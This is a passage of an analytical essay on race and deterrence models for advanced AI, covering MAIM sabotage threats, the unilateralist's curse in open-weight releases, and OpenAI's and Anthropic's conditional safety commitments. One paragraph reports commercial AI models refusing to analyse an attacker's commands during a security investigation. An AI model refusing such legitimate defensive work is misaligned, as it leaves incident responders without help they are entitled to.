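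It is also unclear what the rivals should look for. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps ("salami slicing"), none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that vague threats can work too. For example, American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft, which behave more cautiously near NATO countries than they would if incursions always went unpunished, although nobody has published exactly what would trigger a response.

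Those examples support the narrow point that deterrence doesn't need precision. But a pilot can stay safe by turning around, while an AI developer under a vague threat may not know which activities are safe. The developer's estimate of *f* then rises, which makes restraint less attractive.

### Would sabotage work, and would anyone risk it?

Even a state that sees a rival's bid for superintelligence may not be able to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild facilities, move its work elsewhere or protect it better. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubted the threat in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared the same month as the MAIM proposal. As Mazarr later restated their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

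Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier projects are vulnerable now, and that protecting them would take enough time and money to slow a developer down. This seems true of 2025, but *q* has to be high when someone makes a bid for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents MAIM as an alternative to racing, warns that better defences could make covert sabotage infeasible. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

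The expected loss from escalation, *w*, may be a bigger problem. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, a 2 percent chance of one makes *w* equal to 20, which is already above the example's limit of 16, so the threat would be a bluff.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites several precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American cyber operations against North Korea's, and joint American and Israeli cyber operations against Iran's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project. They are weaker evidence for MAIM, because none of the targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to that of the United States or China today, and because North Korea built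 its weapons despite the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. The taboo against attacking data centres has already weakened. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already at war and hit targets in smaller countries, so its decision is weak evidence of whether China would attack the American mainland in peacetime.

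Nuclear deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked and being able to hit back afterwards, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM offers either. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because rivals disrupt a project to stop a danger, not to retaliate for an attack. Fear of anonymous sabotage can indeed deter a developer. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor signal, because the victim may blame the wrong country or assume an accident.

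### What does a failed bid cost?

Rehman and colleagues raise a serious objection to *L*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat and halts the programme or refuses and the sabotage succeeds. The difference between the two outcomes is therefore close to zero. This is the case in the top row of the table, where a bid is worthwhile at any chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Suppose protection costs 4 but reduces *q* from 80 to 30 percent. With *L* = 0 and *G* = 10, the protected bid is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3, and the unprotected one only 2. The state therefore pays for protection and goes ahead, so MAIM has slowed it down without deterring it.

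Their better answer is to threaten sabotage only over especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to encourage safer ones. A state that gave up only the recursion would keep its other AI, much of which it could lose in an attack, so *L* would be well above zero. The objection is therefore weaker against a narrow ban than against a broad ban on advanced AI, though a narrow ban is harder to monitor.

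### Could the threat start a war?

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first. A country that completes a superintelligence may be able to prevent later attacks, so its rivals can't safely wait for better information. This resembles the bottom row of the nuclear table. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

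In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash studied the danger more generally. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a future shift in power, before any threat is imminent. They developed a framework of the variables that make such attacks more or less likely and applied it to AGI. In the newsletter Import AI's summary, they found that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter also described a dilemma for anyone who briefs policymakers, since explaining how much AI could change the world might also persuade them to attack.

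The same dilemma is inherent in MAIM. A government's threat to sabotage a nuclear power is credible only if the government believes that *D* is very large, but that belief also makes it more willing to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't name Burdette and Demelash, but they accept that preventive war is a risk. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They attribute this danger to the race itself, and think agreed steps on an escalation ladder would give frightened governments options short of war.

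This defence works only if states would attack one another's projects anyway. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees the race that way. If he is right, publicising MAIM could lead governments to fear something they had not been planning for.

Delaney estimated the likelihood of the MAIM prediction by splitting it into three steps: China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost completely (about 70 percent), China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks (about 60 percent), and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, and raising or lowering each by 10 points changes the result to 39 or 15 percent. The second step also counts only actual attacks, so the estimate leaves out the possibility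 that China's threat is convincing enough to work without one.

Delaney argues that whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help to make AI safe, and how someone values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. People who favour MAIM should want data centres to stay somewhat exposed to sabotage, while people who would rather see the United States race should want it to protect data centres.

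Several of MAIM's critics at RAND prefer protection for a different reason. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level in capability, and make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends preparing to withstand the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. In the notation above, these plans are meant to reduce *D*, so that a country has less reason to panic when its rival gets ahead.

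But protecting data centres also reduces *q*, which makes a bid for dominance safer for the country that attempts it. That may not matter much if superintelligence arrives gradually. If a recursion could produce a sudden monopoly, however, resilience would have to protect a country against weapons that nobody has invented yet, and Hendrycks and Khoja would have the better case for keeping projects vulnerable.

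### A game in which both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, provides the formal game that the MAIM proposal lacked. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

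In MAIM, by contrast, sabotage is supposed to remain a threat. The difference arises partly because the game's two players choose once and at the same time. Neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other does, so the prospect of sabotage can't deter either of them. The result resembles the case in which *f* equals *q*. It shows what could happen if states acquired the means of sabotage without good intelligence or communication, but it doesn't test whether a conditional threat would work.

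Root then adds three features that each make the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Repeated play often helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can do the opposite if advantages carry over, because a country that holds its rival back in one round starts the next with a bigger lead.

Cooperation can become possible if the model also includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks may give both countries reason to support nonproliferation. A large enough shared loss had a similar effect in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, since a country in Tan's "suicide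 region" still deploys first if it is certain that its rival will deploy.

### Who took up the idea?

Researchers, advocates and journalists have referred to MAIM by name. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes "Threat of Sabotage" among its scenarios, cites MAIM as a version of it, and says it "may be a default". The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, urged policymakers to implement the whole strategy. A Washington Examiner column, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, explained MAIM to general readers alongside the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*.

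Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, used MAIM as an example of the hype about how AI will transform deterrence. Sarah Kreps took nearly the opposite position to MAIM in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND co-commissioned. She argued that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

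Some of this uptake came through organisations connected to Hendrycks. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which is behind the CAIS Action Fund and also funds AI Frontiers, where he is editor-in-chief. AI Frontiers published both Arnold's criticism and the reply to it. The work at RAND is better evidence of the idea's influence, because several researchers there disagreed with MAIM and still found it necessary to develop alternatives.

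## When many actors can each release something dangerous, who decides?

The players in the earlier models want different things, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everyone wants the same thing. It concerns acts that any member of a group can carry out alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If the members disagree about whether the act would do more good than harm, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. A working-paper version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), dates from the same year as *Racing to the Precipice*.

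"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but there were virtually none until 1859, when a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### One optimist is enough

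Let *V* be the true value of a release, counting its effects on everyone. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases if its estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, an actor releases by mistake only when its error is larger than −*V*. With *F*(*x*) as the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance of a mistake is

$$p = 1 - F(-V).$$

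The group avoids a harmful release only if all *N* actors avoid the mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that someone releases is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Each actor's chance of wrongly approving | 1 actor | 10 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

In the middle row, each actor is right 95 percent of the time, and a majority of the fifty would almost never be wrong. But whether the release happens depends only on the highest estimate. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid more than every other bidder thought the item was worth.

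The curse is worst when a release is harmful but the harm is small compared with the actors' errors in estimating its value. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of mistaking a release with *V* = −1 for a beneficial one, and with four actors the chance that at least one releases it is about 50 percent. At *V* = −3, that chance is only 6 or 7 percent even with fifty actors. Because the harm matters relative to the size of the errors, actors can mistake even a catastrophic release for a beneficial one if nobody can estimate its effects well.

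### Remedies, and when they do harm

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity," under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's excess of action. People could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines. But people can still disagree after long discussion, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous.

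An actor that can't consult the others can discount its own estimate by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group. Suppose that the values of possible releases also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should then release whenever its estimate is above 0, but each of two actors should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require one above 1. With four actors and *V* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a release from 50 to 9 percent. When the release would be good, with *V* = +1, the chance that someone goes ahead falls only from nearly 100 to 94 percent.

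Actors can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group when deciding what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, cuts the 92 percent chance of release in the table to 5 percent. Majority voting lowers the risk further. If five actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving, the chance of a harmful release is 23 percent when they act alone and about 0.1 percent when a majority must agree.

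Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a technology is bad may never develop the ability to use it, so a vote among those who can use it is biased towards using it. A vote among companies able to train the most powerful AI models would have this flaw, because it would leave out everyone who had decided against building them.

These figures also assume independent errors. Suppose instead that there is a 4 percent chance that a flawed safety test misleads all ten actors at once, and that otherwise each errs independently about 1 percent of the time. Each actor is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one releases falls from 40 to 14 percent. The curse is weaker, but voting also helps less, since it can't bring the risk below 4 percent. An actor that discounted its estimate as if the other nine were independent would be too cautious.

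Deference does the most harm when the majority is biased. Suppose a release would do good, but each of five actors independently has a 60 percent chance of thinking it harmful. If each acts alone, at least one will release it 92 percent of the time, but if they vote, a majority will approve only 32 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imaginary vote among them.

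Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The model can then still hold, but its advice depends on whether a group is already too deferential or too independent, and nobody has measured that for AI developers.

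A veto reverses the problem. If a release would do good, and each of ten actors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, a rule that lets anyone block it will stop it 40 percent of the time. The most pessimistic actor now decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution, and conformity means being slower to object. (A company that pauses alone faces a different problem, because its rivals can carry on.)

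### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The curse is only a problem if some releases are harmful, and the formula can't be used to identify which ones are. Bostrom considered that question for AI research in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, since more people could use existing techniques. His main worry was the final stage before superintelligence, when shared algorithms would leave many developers close together and, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrow lead would leave little room for safety. He expected that, with enough competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. This is the same reasoning as the curse, which he doesn't name there, though he lists the curse paper in his references. He cites the race model for the effects of openness on competition.

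A calculation in Bostrom's notes shows how openness could empower small groups. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found all of them with probability (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k*, and a team of *n* with probability (1 − e^(−*nry*))^*k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a team of ten is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person when one idea is missing, but 293 times as likely when three are. Publishing two of the three ideas therefore brings the result within reach of many more small groups. Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic, and it ignores computing power, which may matter more.

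He reached different verdicts for different kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods seemed "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals was generally welcome. For code and science, a project might do best to start open and close later. But a project that plans to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons to want openness.

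*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses a list of factors, with no equations, to assess whether publication mainly helps people who want to misuse AI or people defending against them. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a discovery but not to make it. Publication helps defenders more if they lacked the knowledge, if a fix exists and if the fix is easy to spread.

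Software flaws rate well on this list because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Many misuses of AI rate worse because they are harder to fix. For example, criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion is not a case against publishing in general.

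Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This resembles the principle of conformity, but they cite Bostrom's paper on openness rather than the one on the unilateralist's curse.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, explicitly turned two of their factors into mathematics. If a group would otherwise obtain a substitute for a model at rate λ per year, and the model is worth *q* to it, releasing the model adds an expected

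$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to the group's capability *t* years later. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, release adds 39 percent of *q* for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders, so withholding the model holds the defenders back more. But amateurs with no other source gain nearly all of *q*, and they may be the larger danger. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, the first comparison reverses too.

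The same model can be used to test the idea of giving defenders early access. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. Commey compared four release policies and found that each was best for some parameter values. Permanently restricted access was best in 8 percent of cases when the assumed ranges were narrow and 32 percent when they were wide. The model can help researchers find out what to measure, but it isn't yet a basis for recommending a policy.

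### From GPT-2 to open weights

People discussed these ideas before there was much to apply them to. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, discussed Bostrom's openness paper while it was still a draft. The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and withheld the larger versions for fear that they would be used to produce fake news and spam. It released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, a process that *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) called staged release.

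Others could build models similar to GPT-2, so OpenAI could not decide alone whether one would be released. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking with researchers. Two students at Brown University published their replication, partly to show how easy it was to make, before OpenAI had released its largest version. The situation fits the unilateralist's curse well, except that Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, though they couldn't observe the most skilled attackers.

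Shevlane and Dafoe documented the influence of computer security on OpenAI's staged release. OpenAI called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. It did not mention the unilateralist's curse or Bostrom's analysis when it explained the policy. Its critics also drew on computer security, and one of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

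Staged release can increase the number of people who can act alone. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Weights are the numbers that define how a trained model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. If fifty partners each have a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can recall every copy once the weights are public, so one mistaken approval is enough to make a release irreversible.

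In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the best closed ones. But on one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Comparing a model with existing ones is a fair way to estimate how much risk its release adds. But if every developer relies on this comparison, each release makes the next look harmless, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a rule for the whole field.

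The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, and published its weights eleven days later. American officials considered restrictions, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies opposed in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights but argues, without citing research on the question, that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

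Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website that he opposed a ban on open weights but doubted that broad access would favour defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence took years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His argument has much in common with Shevlane and Dafoe's, but in the post he doesn't mention them, Bostrom's openness paper or the unilateralist's curse.

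An incident that same month supports the letter's argument. The AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff used an open model on their own machines. As Commey cautions, one case can't show how often this happens, and a company could keep a vetted model for emergencies without publishing it.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observed that each developer still decides alone whether to release open weights, with no shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Rules in one country would help only partly because, as Bostrom and colleagues warned, deferring to national laws lets the most optimistic nation decide. Amodei likewise wrote that testing would have to be global and include China. Common tests would give developers less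 to disagree about, but they would also make developers' errors more correlated, so a danger the tests missed could get past all of them at once.

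## How have race models shaped AI companies' safety commitments?

Without common rules, a lot depends on what each developer promises and whether it keeps its promises when a rival gets close. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises that depend on their competitors' behaviour. The reasoning behind these promises often resembles a race model, but there is much less written evidence that a model influenced them.

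### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

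*Racing to the Precipice* had recommended encouraging teams to merge, and this clause could have a similar effect. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level then equals its lead of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. If the runner-up withdraws, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. If the third team withdraws instead, the lead stays at 0.2 and the risk at 80 percent.

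The clause does least to slow a race in the situations where the model predicts the most danger. When two companies are nearly tied, each may expect to finish first, in which case neither has to stop. The clause also covers only projects whose values OpenAI shares, so it would not affect a race against a project that OpenAI distrusted. OpenAI's enmity towards a project that shared its values would presumably be low already, so it would have little reason to cut corners on safety to beat it.

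The 2013 model could plausibly have inspired the clause, but the influence is undocumented, and the charter cites no model. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause. That doesn't establish where he got the idea. The word "merge" fits the model's conclusions, but anyone worried about a race might think of combining the racers without having read the model.

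In a 2023 statement about planning for AGI, OpenAI listed the clause among the ways it had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that mentioned neither the clause nor the charter (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Euronews (2026) pointed out that the promise to step aside was missing. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This differs from the clause, which asks the company that is behind to give up its own attempt, because the companies could all stop together and then all carry on.

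The new principles did not formally replace the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In a public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. The promise is therefore still published, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would act on it. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving the clause out.

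### A game written inside a company

The clearest use of game theory at OpenAI came a year after the charter. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why AI companies might invest too little in safety. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to avoid selling dangerous products. These pressures may be too weak for AI, and competition gives each company a reason to release its systems sooner. Each company could then gain by being a little less careful than the others, even if they might all prefer an industry in which everyone was careful.

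In this game, cooperating means developing AI responsibly and defecting means cutting corners. With the payoff letters T, R, P and S from the start, and *q* as the chance that a rival cooperates, a company does better by cooperating when

$$qR + (1-q)S > qT + (1-q)P.$$

Askell and her co-authors named five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to one term in this inequality:

| Factor | What it means | Change |
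|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is confident that others will cooperate | *q* rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | R rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | S rises |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival brings less | T falls |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | P falls |

Jervis had described the same five changes for states in 1978. Trust, unlike the other four, matters only under some payoffs. With the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), it makes no difference. If R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, rises to 5, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a company should cooperate once it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. If S, the payoff for cooperating while the rival defects, also rises to 1.5, cooperating is best whatever the rival does, so trust again makes no difference.

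The paper proposed four policies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and creating incentives to meet safety standards. Oversight mainly affects *q*, because it lets companies see whether their rivals are careful. Penalties for breaking a standard lower *T*. The paper did not estimate the payoffs for any real companies, so it can't show which policy they need.

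The paper shows that people at an AI company used game theory, and Brundage also knew the 2013 race model. But the paper can't have inspired the charter's clause, which came first, and there is little sign that OpenAI changed its commitments because of it.

### From a pause commitment to a collective action problem

Amodei left OpenAI and became chief executive of Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund call it the first framework of its kind in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and committed to pausing if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy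 models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Williams and Freund explain that the first version, in 2023, already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

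In game-theoretic terms, the 2023 policy was close to a promise to hold back whatever rivals did. By late 2024 it included an exception for when a rival raced, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the pause was binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem". It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

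The term "collective action problem" comes from the same body of theory as the prisoner's dilemma, so its use in Anthropic's announcement (2026) is better evidence of influence than the charter. It is still weak evidence that any particular model had an influence, because the term is common in economics and politics and the announcement cites no race model.

The announcement also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments were acting slowly. Some of the security that Anthropic expected to need was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report it quoted. A company without competitors would also struggle with ambiguous tests, although it could wait for better security.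 Competition therefore explains part of the change, probably a large part, but Anthropic would have had reasons to rewrite the policy anyway.

### Three conditional promises

In place of the general pause commitment, Anthropic made three promises that depend on its competitors. They appear in Appendix A of version 3.0:

| If Anthropic has good evidence that... | ...it will... | Similar strategy in the models |
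|---|---|---|
| it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will have one soon | delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | A leader spends its lead on safety |
| every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying as needed | Restraint in return for restraint |
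| a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Copying a rival's cheap precautions |

Anthropic's promise about being in the lead resembles the leader's behavior in the 2013 model with public capabilities, although the leader in the model uses its lead for safety out of self-interest. The promise would matter more in a market where a company could instead use a long lead to win customers.

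The promise to match careful competitors is a strategy for a stag hunt, but its condition is hard to meet because it covers *all* relevant competitors. If there are five, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to make the strong argument, the chance that all five can is 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. If every company copied this wording before any could show that its models were safe, none would have to do anything, so the promise could help sustain existing restraint but couldn't start it.

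Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

The change in what happens by default may matter more than the wording of the conditions. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax, and now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information the two policies could lead to similar behaviour. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Under the old policy, doubt about competitors favoured keeping the strong safeguards, and under the new one it favours going ahead without them. (Anthropic did keep an unconditional promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.)

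Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has the same three promises but a different definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4, it qualifies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress. The doubling test isn't met if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. The promises to delay therefore apply only to models above a very high capability threshold.

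In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" one in cases the promises don't cover. That November it delayed its newest model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But rivals can't work out in advance what Anthropic will do, so its freedom to pause is not a conditional commitment.

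### When does a careful developer's exit raise the risk?

The case for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy depends on the claim that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped. A small calculation, which is not in the policy, shows when this would be true.

Suppose only the first developer to finish can cause a disaster. The careful developer finishes first with probability *w*, and its system then causes a disaster with probability *c*. If a rival finishes first, the probability of disaster is *r*. While the careful developer stays in the race, the total risk is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*r*.

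If it leaves, two things may happen to the rivals. They face less pressure, which might lower their risk by an amount *a*. They also lose the benefit of the careful developer's research and example, which might raise their risk by *b*. The total risk becomes *r* − *a* + *b*, so leaving makes the world less safe when

$$w(r - c) + b > a.$$

If the careful developer has a 30 percent chance of winning the race (*w*), and the risk is 10 percent if it wins (*c*) and 30 percent if a rival wins (*r*), the total risk is 24 percent. If the careful developer leaves and the rivals don't change, the risk rises to 30 percent, so Anthropic's reasoning holds. The reasoning fails if reduced competitive pressure lowers the rivals' risk by more than 6 points and the rivals lose nothing from the developer's absence.

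Whether a careful developer should leave the race also depends on whether more than one system could cause a disaster. If the developer and its rivals would all eventually deploy, with independent risks of 10 and 30 percent, the total risk is 37 percent if the developer stays and 30 percent if it leaves. Leaving therefore makes the world safer unless it raises the rivals' risk by more than 7 points. Whether a country should join a race it can't stop likewise depends on how much danger another racer adds.

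The 2013 model mostly weighs against Anthropic's argument. Its teams are equally inclined to take care, and none produces safety research that others can use, so a team's exit mainly reduces the pressure on the rest. With µ = 1.5 and enmity 1, going from five uninformed teams to four lowers the risk from 70 to 62.5 percent. The case for a developer staying requires the further assumption that it is more careful than its rivals or makes them more careful. Either may be true of Anthropic, but the model doesn't include these assumptions.

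Some of these quantities can be measured roughly. Outside evaluators could compare *c* and *r* by testing every developer's models and safeguards in the same way. A developer far behind the leaders has a small *w*, so its exit would matter little unless its research was unusually influential. Researchers could learn about *a* by watching whether rivals slow down or take more care when a careful developer delays a model.

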